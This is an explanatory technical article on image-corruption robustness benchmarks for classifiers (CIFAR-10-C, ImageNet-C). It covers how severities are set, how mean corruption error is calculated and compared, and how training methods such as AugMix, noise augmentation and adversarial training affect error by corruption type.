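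When a paper discloses that it trained on a test corruption, readers can discount the affected scores. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) reports training one network on Gaussian noise at exactly the five strengths used in ImageNet-C, so that network's score on Gaussian noise is not evidence of robustness to unseen corruptions. The paper also reports clear gains on corruptions other than noise, which are better evidence.

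The validation types are meant for choosing settings, because choosing them by the score on the 15 main types could inflate that score, just as choosing them on the clean test set can inflate test accuracy.

Researchers should also test on the published files. The instructions that accompany the Hendrycks and Dietterich code strongly recommend this over recomputing the corruptions, because it gives everyone the same images. Running the code again would produce different noise and clouds. Changes to the code can also alter the images. For example, yamle's programmers rewrote the motion blur to avoid a library that the original needed, so their blurred images may not match the published ones. The download page gives a checksum, a short code computed from the file, which researchers can use to confirm that they have the same data.

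A corruption's name and severity are not enough to identify the images. "Gaussian noise at severity 5" means a standard deviation of 0.10 in CIFAR-10-C but 0.38 in ImageNet-C. *ConwayNet* (2026) tests noise at the five ImageNet-C values and four higher ones, up to 1.20. *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification* (2026) uses its own three levels, chosen by how degraded the images looked in preliminary experiments. Its "mild" Gaussian noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, the strongest level in CIFAR-10-C.

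### How hard each severity is

Hendrycks and Dietterich set the severities by hand and describe no procedure for choosing the values. They intended the damage to range from negligible to so severe that images are barely recognisable. Severity 3 of one corruption type is not necessarily as hard as severity 3 of another.

Some corruptions are harder to classify than others. An ordinary ResNet-18 in *ODF-Net* (2026) had an accuracy of 62% on Gaussian noise, 68% on shot noise and 75% on defocus blur, averaged over the five severities. Judging by the parameter values, shot noise was probably easier than Gaussian noise because it is weaker at the lower severities and in dark areas, although the two are about equally strong at severity 5 for mid-grey pixels.

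A more systematic way to set severities is to measure how much each one changes the image. Zhang, Prasse and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild*, did this for six corruptions of their own, which imitate faults such as dead pixels and missing scan lines. They used two measures. The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels (dB), depends on the average squared change in the pixel values:

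PSNR = −10 × log₁₀(average squared change)

A lower PSNR means more damage. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares local patterns of light and dark, and equals 1 for identical images.

Zhang and colleagues measured PSNR and SSIM on 500 images from each dataset before they tested any classifier. They required each severity to damage the images more than the one before. Based on the levels of the original benchmark, they also aimed for a PSNR of about 25 dB at severity 1, and a PSNR of 12 to 14 dB with an SSIM of 0.30 to 0.40 at severity 5. For dead pixels, they therefore switched off 1%, 3%, 7%, 13% and 22% of the pixels at severities 1 to 5.

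They also measured four corruption types from the published CIFAR-10-C files, which lets us check the parameter values above. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.04 has an average squared change of 0.0016, so its PSNR should be 28.0 dB. At 0.10 it should be 20.0 dB. The measured values were slightly higher, at 28.1 and 20.3 dB, as expected from clipping.

The next table compares these measurements with the accuracy of one of their classifiers, which uses CLIP, a large network pretrained on images and text. The classifier's accuracy on the clean CIFAR-10 test images was 94.8%. The last two corruptions are their own. Patch masking covers one large area of the image, and structured dropout removes pixels in a regular grid.

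| Corruption | PSNR, severity 1 | PSNR, severity 5 | Accuracy, severity 1 | Accuracy, severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 26.2 dB | 15.1 dB | 95% | 74% |
| Motion blur | 27.8 dB | 21.4 dB | 91% | 72% |
| JPEG compression | 31.2 dB | 27.6 dB | 84% | 66% |
| Gaussian noise | 28.1 dB | 20.3 dB | 81% | 40% |
| Patch masking | 22.8 dB | 11.1 dB | 93% | 62% |
| Structured dropout | 23.9 dB | 11.8 dB | 92% | 23% |

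Calibration by PSNR orders the severities within a corruption type, but it does not make different types equally hard. Fog at severity 5 changes the pixel values much more than Gaussian noise, yet the classifier got 74% of the foggy images right and only 40% of the noisy ones. Patch masking and structured dropout have nearly the same PSNR at severity 5, but accuracy was 62% on the first and 23% on the second. Zhang and colleagues warn that severities are comparable only within a type. These accuracies come from one kind of classifier, and another kind might do poorly on different types.

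Motion blur has only four distinct severities in practice. In the published files, severities 3 and 4 have the same PSNR (22.7 dB), SSIM (0.79) and accuracy (79%), because both use a blur with a spread of 2 pixels. Severity 4 only extends the line along which the code averages, adding pixels whose weight is close to zero.

Since the severity levels are not equally hard, any average over them depends partly on the values Hendrycks and Dietterich chose. Their original corruption error divides a classifier's errors by those of a baseline classifier to adjust for differences between corruption types.

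Very strong corruption can also make it unfair to score a classifier against the original label. *SwordBench* (2026) left severity 5 of ImageNet-C out of its tests because it often hid the object. CIFAR-10-C uses weaker settings than ImageNet-C for most corruption types, but its images have much less detail to begin with.

### What 32 by 32 pixels limits

CIFAR-10-C uses weaker settings than ImageNet-C because its images are smaller. ImageNet-C uses a defocus disc with a radius of 3 to 10 pixels, on images that are usually 224 pixels wide. A disc with a radius of 10 pixels is 21 pixels across, about two thirds of the width of a CIFAR-10 image, and would leave little more than blurred colour. Noise is probably also more harmful on small images, because an object covers fewer pixels over which random changes can average out.

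Some corruptions are hard to tell apart in images with so few pixels. Real defocus spreads each point of light into a disc, but at severities 1 to 3 the disc in the CIFAR-10 version is only the central pixel, which leaves just a Gaussian blur with a spread of 0.4, 0.5 or 0.6 pixels. The validation type called Gaussian blur has spreads of 0.4 and 0.6 pixels at its first two severities, so it is almost identical to defocus blur at severities 1 and 3. Tuning a method on this validation type is therefore in effect tuning it on part of the test.

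In the 2018 version of their paper, Hendrycks and Dietterich reported that results on corrupted images of 32 by 32 pixels did not predict robustness on larger ones. The corresponding passage in the 2019 version only lists CIFAR-10-C among the available editions. An early version of the instructions for their code recommended CIFAR-10-C for quicker experiments, but warned that improvements on it might be "much less indicative" of improvements on ImageNet-C.

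## How mean corruption error is calculated

Testing a classifier on the 15 main corruption types at five severities gives 75 error rates. The mean corruption error (mCE) reduces them to one number. Hendrycks and Dietterich defined it for ImageNet-C as a comparison with an older network, AlexNet. Papers on CIFAR-10-C usually leave out the comparison but often keep the name, so two figures called mCE can measure different things.

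### Corruption error and its average

Let E(s, c) be the classifier's error on corruption type c at severity s, and let A(s, c) be AlexNet's error on the same images. AlexNet is an ImageNet network from 2012. The corruption error (CE) for type c is:

CE(c) = [E(1, c) + E(2, c) + … + E(5, c)] ÷ [A(1, c) + A(2, c) + … + A(5, c)]

mCE = average of CE(c) over the 15 types

Researchers usually give CE and mCE as percentages, so AlexNet has an mCE of 100%. A CE of 50% means the classifier makes half as many mistakes as AlexNet on that corruption type, not that it gets half the images wrong.

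Some corruption types are harder than others. Hendrycks and Dietterich give the example of fog, which often hides an object more than a change in brightness does. AlexNet's average error on ImageNet-C ranges from 56.5% on brightness to 92.3% on impulse noise. Dividing a classifier's error on each type by AlexNet's puts the types on a common scale before averaging.

Hendrycks and Dietterich write that "any baseline will do" in place of AlexNet, even one that gets every image wrong. With that baseline, every denominator is 100% and the mCE is the plain average error. Researchers who use AlexNet don't need to run it again, because *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2021) lists its error on all 19 ImageNet-C corruption types to six decimal places.

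The next table shows the calculation for ResNet-50. The first two columns of figures are from Hendrycks and Dietterich, and multiplying them gives the third.

| Corruption type | AlexNet's error | ResNet-50's CE | ResNet-50's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 88.6% | 80% | 71% |
| Shot noise | 89.4% | 82% | 73% |
| Impulse noise | 92.3% | 83% | 77% |
| Defocus blur | 82.0% | 75% | 62% |
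| Glass blur | 82.6% | 89% | 74% |
| Motion blur | 78.6% | 78% | 61% |
| Zoom blur | 79.8% | 80% | 64% |
| Snow | 86.7% | 78% | 68% |
| Frost | 82.7% | 75% | 62% |
| Fog | 81.9% | 66% | 54% |
| Brightness | 56.5% | 57% | 32% |
| Contrast | 85.3% | 71% | 61% |
| Elastic distortion | 64.6% | 85% | 55% |
| Pixelation | 71.8% | 77% | 55% |
| JPEG compression | 60.7% | 77% | 47% |

The 15 CEs add up to 1,153, an average of 76.9%. The published mCE is 76.7%. Rounding each CE to a whole per cent can move the average by up to half a point, so the two figures are consistent.

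ResNet-50's plain average error is about 61%, compared with 79% for AlexNet. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (Fischer and Alemi, 2020) reports both mCE and plain average error for its ImageNet classifiers. One of its ResNet-50 networks has an mCE of 77.7% and a plain average error of 61.5%.

### The plain average on CIFAR-10-C

The unnormalised mCE has no baseline:

unnormalised mCE = average of E(s, c) over the five severities and 15 types

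*AugMix* (Hendrycks, Mu et al., 2019), a paper on data augmentation, uses this form for CIFAR-10-C and the AlexNet form for ImageNet-C. Its printed formula sums the errors at the five severities without dividing by five, but the text describes the result as an average, and the published percentages are averages, such as 27.5% for an ordinary ResNeXt network on CIFAR-10-C.

*PixMix* (Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues, 2021), another paper on data augmentation, calls the plain average simply "mCE". *ODF-Net* does too, but says in a footnote that its figures are not comparable with AlexNet-normalised ones.

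The choice between the two forms can reverse a ranking. Suppose there are only two corruption types, brightness and noise, and the baseline's error is 20% on brightness and 80% on noise.

| | Error on brightness | Error on noise | Normalised mCE | Unnormalised mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 20% | 80% | 100% | 50% |
| Model A | 10% | 60% | 62.5% | 35% |
| Model B | 14% | 52% | 67.5% | 33% |

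Model A's CEs are 10 ÷ 20 = 50% and 60 ÷ 80 = 75%, which average 62.5%. Model B's are 70% and 65%, which average 67.5%. Model A is therefore better on the normalised mCE, although model B is better on the plain average.

A percentage point of error counts for more on corruptions where the baseline does well. With baseline errors of 20% on brightness and 80% on noise, one more point of error adds 5 points to the CE for brightness (1 ÷ 20) but only 1.25 to the CE for noise (1 ÷ 80). Normalising therefore ranks classifiers in the same order as a weighted average of their errors, with 80% of the weight on brightness and 20% on noise.

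Those weights depend on the baseline's errors, not on how often each corruption occurs. If bright images and noisy images are equally common, model B makes fewer mistakes. Model A makes fewer only if more than two thirds of the images are bright. The effect is milder on ImageNet-C because AlexNet's errors differ less between corruptions. There, a point of error on brightness counts about 1.6 times as much as a point on impulse noise.

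### Relative mCE

A low mCE can simply reflect a low clean error. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore also defined a relative CE, which measures how much the error rises when the images are corrupted. They print it in this form:

relative CE(c) = [sum over s of E(s, c) − E(clean)] ÷ [sum over s of A(s, c) − A(clean)]

This formula could mean subtracting the clean error at each of the five severities or only once, after the sum. *Noisy Learning for Neural ODEs Acts as a Robustness Locus Widening* (2022) repeats the ambiguous form. *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (2023) and *DFM-X* (2023) add brackets that place the subtraction inside the sum.

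The published results show that the brackets are right. On JPEG compression, ResNet-50 has an average error of 46.7% and AlexNet 60.7%, and their clean errors are 23.9% and 43.5%. The two readings give:

- clean error subtracted at each severity: (46.7 − 23.9) ÷ (60.7 − 43.5) = 133%;
- clean error subtracted once: (5 × 46.7 − 23.9) ÷ (5 × 60.7 − 43.5) = 81%.

Hendrycks and Dietterich's table has 132%, which fits only the first reading once rounding is allowed for. The formula is therefore:

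relative CE(c) = (classifier's average error on c − its clean error) ÷ (AlexNet's average error on c − its clean error)

The relative mCE is the average of these values over the 15 types. For ResNet-50 it is 105.0%.

The relative mCE is only useful alongside the clean error, because a classifier that guesses at random on CIFAR-10 has an error of 90% with or without corruption and so gets a relative mCE of zero, a perfect score. The measure is also very sensitive to corruption types that hardly affect AlexNet, because it divides by AlexNet's increase in error. For example, JPEG compression raises AlexNet's error by only 17 points. SqueezeNet, a small network with about the same clean error as AlexNet, gets 81% of the JPEG images wrong, and its relative CE for that type is 229%.

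### From AlexNet to ResNet

Hendrycks and Dietterich used the two measures to ask whether better ImageNet networks had also become more robust.

| Network | Clean error | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| SqueezeNet | 41.8% | 104.4% | 117.9% |
| VGG-11 | 31.0% | 93.5% | 123.3% |
| VGG-19 | 27.6% | 88.9% | 122.9% |
| VGG-19 with batch normalisation | 25.8% | 81.6% | 111.1% |
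| ResNet-18 | 30.2% | 84.7% | 103.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7% | 105.0% |

The mCE fell by almost a quarter from AlexNet to ResNet-50, but the relative mCE rose slightly. Corruption raises AlexNet's error rate by about 35 points, from 43.5% to 79%, and ResNet-50's by about 37 points, from 23.9% to 61%. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that greater accuracy explained most of the improvement and that robustness itself had barely changed.

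Comparing increases in error in percentage points may put ResNet-50 at a disadvantage because it has more correct answers to lose than AlexNet. The probit scale, on which accuracy on shifted data is often linear in accuracy on the original data, adjusts for this difference. AlexNet and ResNet-50 both lose about one unit on that scale, so the conclusion still holds.

Some networks of the period improved on corrupted images by more than their clean error would suggest. DenseNet-121 has a clean error of 25.6%, higher than ResNet-50's, yet its mCE is 73.4% and its relative mCE is 92.8%. The large ResNeXt-101 has a clean error of 21.0%, an mCE of 62.2%, and a relative mCE of 80.1%.

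### What one average hides

A classifier can do badly on one corruption type without much effect on its mCE. With 15 types, a 15 percentage point rise in error on one type raises the plain average by one point. The ordinary ResNet-18 in *ODF-Net* has an average error of 29.8% on CIFAR-10-C, but its error is 16% on brightness and 48% on glass blur.

The average error can also fall while the error on one corruption rises. *ODF-Net*'s modified version of ResNet-50 lowered the average error from 31.0% to 25.2% but raised the error on fog from 25% to 33%. *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (2026) applies the mCE to faulty sensor data and reports the error in the worst scenario separately, because it treats the mCE as a comparison with a baseline, not a way to identify the worst scenario.

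The average over severities doesn't show how quickly a classifier's error rises as the corruption gets more severe. Suppose one classifier has errors of 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% at severities 1 to 5, and another has 26%, 28%, 30%, 32% and 34%. Both average 30%, but the first is much better on mildly corrupted images, which may be most of the images it is used on, and the second is better on badly corrupted ones. *Random Feature Gaussian Process Attention* (2026) reports a separate average for each severity, with clean images as severity 0.

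Neither form of mCE measures how much corruption raises a classifier's error above its clean error. In the *AugMix* experiments, an ordinary ResNeXt and one trained on adversarial images had almost the same average error on CIFAR-10-C, 27.5% and 27.0%. Their clean errors were 4.3% and 15.4%, so corruption raised the first network's error by about 23 percentage points and the second's by about 12.

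The ratio of corrupted to clean error would not be a safe replacement for mean corruption error, because it stays the same if a change to the classifier doubles both errors. *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* points out that comparison with a fixed baseline can catch such a change.

### Why published figures may not be comparable

*Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks* (2026) and *Random Feature Gaussian Process Attention* average over all 19 corruption types instead of the 15 main ones. For AlexNet on ImageNet-C, this would lower the plain average error only slightly, from 78.9% to 78.1%. The change could be larger for other classifiers, particularly if their designers used the four extra types to choose settings.

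Mean corruption error depends heavily on which severities are included. *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* (Nam, Kim and colleagues, 2025) uses only severity 5 of CIFAR-10-C. This is common in research on test-time adaptation, where a classifier adjusts itself to the test images without seeing their labels. The mean error at severity 5 alone is normally much higher than the mean over all five severities.

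Test-time adaptation can also change the results. Many networks rescale their internal values using averages measured on the training images. *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?* (2026) compares this with using averages from the current batch of test images. On corrupted CIFAR images at severity 5, switching to the test-batch averages raised one network's mean accuracy from 33% to 54% without retraining. A fair comparison has to separate classifiers that see one image at a time from those that can use a whole batch with the same corruption.

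Baselines also vary between papers. *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks* normalises its CIFAR-10-C errors by those of a ResNet-18, while *uTHCD-C* (2026), a benchmark of corrupted Tamil handwriting with ten corruption types, uses VGG16-BN. Fischer and Alemi report normalised mCEs of 61.2 and 52.0 for two CIFAR-10 classifiers, using another paper's baseline. These figures are ratios, so they can't be compared directly with an error rate such as the 27.5% of an ordinary ResNeXt. Fischer and Alemi also warn against comparing them with other papers' results, because they trained their classifiers on images that included changes in brightness and contrast.

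Results for the same network design can differ even with the same formula and baseline. On ImageNet-C, an ordinary ResNet-50 has an mCE of 76.7% in the original benchmark, 78.2% in *PixMix* and 80.6% in *AugMix*, with a clean error of 23.9% each time. The gap between the original benchmark and *AugMix* varies by corruption type. The CE for Gaussian noise is nearly the same (80% and 79%), but the CE for brightness is 57% in the original benchmark and 65% in *AugMix*.

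Such gaps can distort comparisons between methods. Patch Uniform, a training method that adds noise to parts of the images, has an mCE of 74.3%. That is 2.4 points better than the original ResNet-50 figure, but 6.3 points better than the 80.6% of the ResNet-50 it was actually compared with. The instructions for Hendrycks and Dietterich's code include a warning about this for readers of their results table.

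File compression is one known cause of differences in results on ImageNet-C. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) found that classifiers did worse on the published JPEG files than on the same corruptions computed in memory, without the extra compression. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) therefore treats the two as separate tests. CIFAR-10-C avoids this problem because its files are uncompressed.

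### 750,000 images from 10,000 photographs

The 750,000 images of the 15 main types consist of 75 corrupted versions of each of the same 10,000 photographs, so their errors are not independent. Treating them as independent would give an average error of 30% a standard error of only 0.05 percentage points, which is too small. A dog in an unusual pose may be hard to recognise in all 75 versions, and a wrong label is repeated in all 75. The 54 labels that Northcutt and colleagues' workers rejected therefore affect 4,050 corrupted images.

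A better calculation treats each original photograph as one observation. Let m be the share of its 75 copies that the classifier gets wrong. The unnormalised mCE is the average of m over the 10,000 photographs, and its standard error is:

standard error = standard deviation of m ÷ √10,000

If the classifier got either all or none of each photograph's copies right, the standard error would be 0.46 points at an average error of 30%, about nine times the naive figure. The standard error for real classifiers should fall between the two. To compare two classifiers, one can apply the same formula to the difference between their values of m for each photograph.

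This standard error covers only the choice of photographs. It leaves out the choice of corruption types, which Hendrycks and Dietterich selected by hand, and randomness in training. *ODF-Net* reports that across three random seeds, the same ResNet-18 had a standard deviation of 1.2 points in average error and 3.8 points in error on Gaussian noise. A half-point lead from a single training run is therefore weak evidence, however many corrupted images were tested.

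For others to interpret and compare an mCE, a paper should state:

- the clean error and the plain average error, together with the baseline's errors if it also gives a normalised mCE;
- which corruption types and severities the average includes;
- the error for each type, and the average for each severity;
- whether the images came from the published files;
- whether the classifier trained on similar corruptions or adapted to the test images;
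- how many training runs there were, and how much their results varied.

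## How training methods change corruption error

An ordinary network misclassifies about 27% of the corrupted CIFAR-10 images, averaged over corruption types and severities. Between 2019 and 2022, researchers reduced this error to about 7%, mostly by training on altered images. However, some methods that help greatly against noise make a network worse on fog and low contrast.

### The RobustBench table

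Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, set up public rankings of robust classifiers. For corruptions, they use the plain average accuracy over types and severities, so subtracting it from 100% gives the unnormalised mCE. The RobustBench table for CIFAR-10-C has 23 entries, the newest from 2022. Seven of them are:

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on corrupted images | Unnormalised mCE |
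|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.78% | 73.46% | 26.5% |
| Adversarial training with large distortions | 85.29% | 76.37% | 23.6% |
| Gaussian noise on half the training images | 93.24% | 85.04% | 15.0% |
| AugMix | 95.83% | 89.09% | 10.9% |
| AugMix with RLAT, a form of adversarial training | 94.75% | 89.60% | 10.4% |
| NoisyMix | 96.73% | 92.78% | 7.2% |
| Ensemble of pruned networks | 96.56% | 92.78% | 7.2% |

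The ensemble combines the predictions of several networks, each pruned to remove 95% of its parameters. NoisyMix combines data augmentation with added noise, so its score may partly reflect training on corruptions similar to the test's noise types.

The ordinary network and the one trained with AugMix and RLAT have almost the same clean accuracy, but corruption lowers the first network's accuracy by 21 percentage points and the second's by only 5. Neither better clean accuracy nor network design can explain the gain. Although the two entries use different networks, *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions* (Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2021) reports nearly the same improvement when the same small network, a ResNet-18, is trained both ways, with corruption error falling from 25.4% to 10.4%.

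Extra training images also help. Of two RobustBench entries with the same network and type of adversarial training, the one trained on extra images has an mCE of 12.3%, compared with 15.1% for the other. The difference in clean error is larger, 5.3% compared with 9.1%, so the extra images mainly made the network more accurate in general.

### AugMix step by step

AugMix, the data augmentation method of Hendrycks and colleagues, turns each training image into a random mixture of altered copies:

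1. It makes three copies of the image and applies one to three random operations to each, such as rotating, shifting or reducing the number of colour levels.
2. It averages the three copies pixel by pixel, with random weights that add up to one.
3. It averages the result with the original image, again with a random weight.

As a formula, with random weights m, w₁, w₂ and w₃:

new image = m × original + (1 − m) × (w₁ × copy 1 + w₂ × copy 2 + w₃ × copy 3)

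If m is 0.4 and the copies' weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the original contributes 40% of the new image and the copies contribute 30%, 18% and 12%. Applying many operations one after another gives more variety, but soon makes the image unrecognisable. Averaging the copies with the original can add variety while keeping the image recognisable.

Hendrycks and colleagues left out operations that change contrast, colour, brightness or sharpness, and used no noise or blur, so that the test corruptions would remain unseen.

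AugMix also penalises the network for giving different answers to different versions of the same image. For each training image, the network produces three lists of class probabilities, p₁ for the original and p₂ and p₃ for two separate mixtures. With M as the average of the three lists, the penalty is:

JS = [KL(p₁, M) + KL(p₂, M) + KL(p₃, M)] ÷ 3

KL(p, M) = sum over classes of p × ln(p ÷ M)

This quantity, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is zero when the three lists are identical. Suppose the network gives "dog" a probability of 90% on the original, 90% on the first mixture and 30% on the second, and assigns the remaining probability to "cat" each time. The average for "dog" is 70%, and the penalty is 0.19. Training adds this penalty, multiplied by a fixed weight, to the usual penalty for wrong answers.

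Hendrycks and colleagues tested four kinds of network on CIFAR-10-C, and the table gives the unnormalised mCE. Mixup, an older method, trains on weighted averages of two different images.

| Network | Ordinary | Mixup | Adversarial training | AugMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AllConvNet | 30.8% | 24.6% | 28.1% | 15.0% |
| DenseNet | 30.7% | 24.6% | 27.6% | 12.7% |
| Wide ResNet | 26.9% | 22.3% | 26.2% | 11.2% |
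| ResNeXt | 27.5% | 22.6% | 27.0% | 10.9% |

AugMix more than halved the average mCE, from 29.0% to 12.5%, while the clean error hardly changed (5.4% and 5.1%). Two other augmentation methods, Cutout and CutMix, lowered the clean error slightly but raised the mCE to about 30%.

Most of AugMix's gain comes from the variety of its augmentations. Applying a single random chain of operations to each image lowered the Wide ResNet's mCE from 26.9% to 17.0%, and adding the consistency penalty lowered it to 14.7%. Mixing several chains without the penalty gave 13.1%, and the full method, which combines both, gave 11.2%.

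AugMix lowered the error on CIFAR-10-C for every corruption type. Hendrycks and colleagues give exact figures by type for ImageNet-C, where AugMix lowered the normalised mCE from 80.6% to 68.4%. Corruption error fell from 79% to 58% on contrast and from 79% to 65% on Gaussian noise. It fell least on brightness, from 65% to 58%.

### Noise augmentation and adversarial training

Noise augmentation adds random noise to the training images. Gaussian noise is one of the 15 test corruptions, so a network trained on it has an advantage on that corruption, and probably on shot and impulse noise too.

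When Kireev and colleagues added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to every training image, the network did best on images with almost exactly that much noise and worse on images with less or more. This happened because each image has 3,072 values, so the total size of the random changes is nearly the same each time, and the network trains at only one distance from the clean images. When they used stronger noise but left half the images clean, the mCE fell from 19.5% to 15.0%.

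Adversarial training replaces random noise with the most harmful small distortion. For an image x with class y, it minimises:

largest value of penalty(x + δ, y), over all distortions δ of size at most ε

Finding the exact maximum is too slow, so Kireev and colleagues approximated it in one step. They calculated the direction in which changing the pixels raises the penalty fastest, moved the image a distance ε in that direction, and trained on the result. Distance here is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes.

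The best distance for corruptions turned out to be smaller than the one researchers usually choose for defence against attacks:

| Size of distortion (ε) | 0 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unnormalised mCE | 25.4% | 21.8% | 18.1% | 16.6% | 17.1% | 20.6% | 26.3% |

The usual distortion size is 0.5. Larger distortions also raise the clean error, which eventually cancels the benefit. This helps explain why earlier studies disagreed about adversarial training. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, for instance, found that adversarial training could make ImageNet networks much worse on corrupted images. According to Kireev and colleagues, such studies used existing networks without adjusting the distortion size. Even with the size adjusted, the gain on larger images was small. On a 100-class version of ImageNet,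 the average error fell from 52.5% to 51.6%.

It is surprising that training with a distortion of 0.1 helps at all, because typical corruptions change an image about ten times as much. By contrast, robustness to attacks barely extends beyond the distortion size used in training.

RLAT (relaxed LPIPS adversarial training), Kireev and colleagues' own variant, also distorts the values inside the network at several layers, because distances between these values match human judgements of similarity better than pixel distances do. The next table compares the methods by corruption type on the same ResNet-18, with results averaged over the five severities.

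| Corruption type | Ordinary | Noise on half the images | Adversarial (ε = 0.1) | RLAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 52.9% | 9.2% | 16.6% | 14.0% |
| Impulse noise | 48.6% | 12.7% | 24.9% | 20.4% |
| Glass blur | 43.4% | 20.7% | 22.8% | 19.6% |
| Defocus blur | 16.2% | 13.5% | 12.9% | 12.8% |
| Motion blur | 20.9% | 17.8% | 17.7% | 17.7% |
| JPEG compression | 20.7% | 10.2% | 9.8% | 9.5% |
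| Brightness | 6.7% | 8.8% | 8.0% | 8.5% |
| Fog | 11.5% | 21.3% | 22.5% | 23.3% |
| Contrast | 23.6% | 33.7% | 36.5% | 37.4% |
| Average of all 15 types | 25.4% | 15.0% | 16.6% | 15.9% |

All three methods greatly reduced error on noise but roughly doubled it on fog and raised it by 10 to 14 points on contrast. A user whose camera often faces fog would be better off with the ordinary network, despite its much higher average error.

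Kireev and colleagues chose their settings by the score on the test corruptions, which could make the results look better than they should. When they chose again using the four validation corruptions, the best distortion size stayed the same for every adversarial method except one.

### Broad patterns and fine detail

*A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) offers an explanation for the trade-off between noise and fog. Any image is a sum of wave patterns of different frequencies. Low frequencies are the broad, gradual changes, such as a bright sky above dark ground, and high frequencies are the fine detail that changes from pixel to pixel.

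Yin and colleagues subtracted each original image from its corrupted copy and measured the frequencies of the difference. Gaussian noise affects all frequencies equally, so it obscures faint, fine detail first. Fog and reduced contrast mainly change the low frequencies.

They then added wave patterns of equal strength to 1,000 test images, one pattern at a time. The ordinary network made many mistakes at all but the lowest frequencies. Networks trained with noise or adversarial distortions did much better at high frequencies but worse at the lowest ones. These networks have apparently learned to ignore fine detail and rely on broad patterns, which makes them more vulnerable to fog, because fog changes those patterns.

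A more direct test removed high frequencies from every training and test image. As expected, the error fell from 27% to 11% on Gaussian blur, but rose from 10% to 18% on fog and from 18% to 31% on contrast.

The explanation works less well for corruptions made of broad patterns, such as fog. Yin and colleagues trained a network on artificial noise with the same frequencies as fog, expecting it to do better on the benchmark's fog images. It did worse at every severity, and at severity 5 its error rose from 26% to 54%. They suggest that a network can ignore fine detail and still classify images well, but can't ignore broad patterns because these carry most of the information in a photograph.

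More varied augmentation avoided much of the trade-off. AutoAugment is a set of image operations that an automated search selected for high clean accuracy. Yin and colleagues removed its brightness and contrast operations and compared the reduced set with the other methods on a Wide ResNet. Their 15 corruption types include two validation types instead of Gaussian noise and frost.

| Test images | Ordinary | Noise | Adversarial | AutoAugment |
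|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 4% | 6% | 13% | 3% |
| Shot noise | 32% | 8% | 17% | 22% |
| Gaussian blur | 27% | 21% | 18% | 12% |
| Brightness | 5% | 8% | 13% | 4% |
| Fog | 10% | 28% | 27% | 5% |
| Contrast | 18% | 43% | 23% | 5% |
| Pixelation | 27% | 10% | 15% | 29% |
| Plain average of 15 types | 23% | 17% | 19% | 14% |
| mCE relative to the ordinary network | 100% | 98% | 108% | 64% |

AutoAugment did better than the ordinary network on every corruption type except pixelation. Adversarial training lowered the plain average mCE from 23% to 19% but raised the normalised mCE to 108%, mainly because the errors on fog and brightness more than doubled.

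AutoAugment helped much less in the AugMix experiments, lowering a Wide ResNet's mCE only from 26.9% to 23.9%. The two studies used different networks, but Hendrycks and colleagues had also removed the colour, sharpness and Cutout operations, which Yin and colleagues had not. Part of AutoAugment's success in Yin and colleagues' experiments may therefore have come from operations that resemble the test corruptions.

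### Test-time adaptation

Unlike all the methods so far, test-time adaptation changes the network during testing, without using the labels. Some methods only recalculate the averages the network uses to rescale its internal values. Others adjust its parameters, for example to make its predictions more confident.

The mCE of a fixed network measures how well it handles corruptions it has never seen. A network that adapts during testing usually receives many images with the same corruption, so its score instead measures how well it does after some exposure to that corruption. That measurement is more relevant to a camera that spends hours in fog than to a website where each user uploads one photograph with its own kind of corruption.

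RobustBench excludes classifiers that run an optimisation during testing. Croce and colleagues introduced this rule because standard adversarial attacks can't reliably assess such classifiers, but it would also rule out many adaptation methods.

Adaptation can also increase error. A technical note, *Zero-Training Feature-Space Alignment via Information Geometry* (2026), compares several adaptation methods on CIFAR-10-C with a ResNet-50. At severity 3, AdaNPC lowered the error on Gaussian noise from 69% to 58% but raised the error on motion blur from 54% to 55%. LAME raised the error on Gaussian noise to 73%. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026) reports a larger failure on a harder dataset. CLIP had an average accuracy of 25.5% without adaptation. Most adaptation methods changed this by less than two points, but one reduced it to 3.9%.

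### Results from 2025 and 2026

Large pretrained networks can still have high error on CIFAR-10-C. CLIP can classify images without training on CIFAR-10 by comparing each image with a short text for every class. *Mint* (2025) gives an average error of 41.0% for one version of CLIP used this way, probably at severity 5, the usual setting in research on adaptation. Kireev and colleagues' ordinary ResNet-18 had a similar error at severity 5 (42.1%), while their network trained with AugMix and RLAT had 16.7%.

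CLIP's errors by type were:

- noise: 65% on Gaussian, 60% on shot and 57% on impulse noise;
- blur: 59% on glass, 36% on motion and 30% on defocus and zoom blur;
- contrast: 36%;
- fog: 33%;
- brightness: 19%.

*Mint*'s own adaptation method lowered the average error to 29.0–29.5%, depending on the settings. This is still far above the 16.7%, but the comparison is uneven because CLIP was not trained on CIFAR-10's small images.

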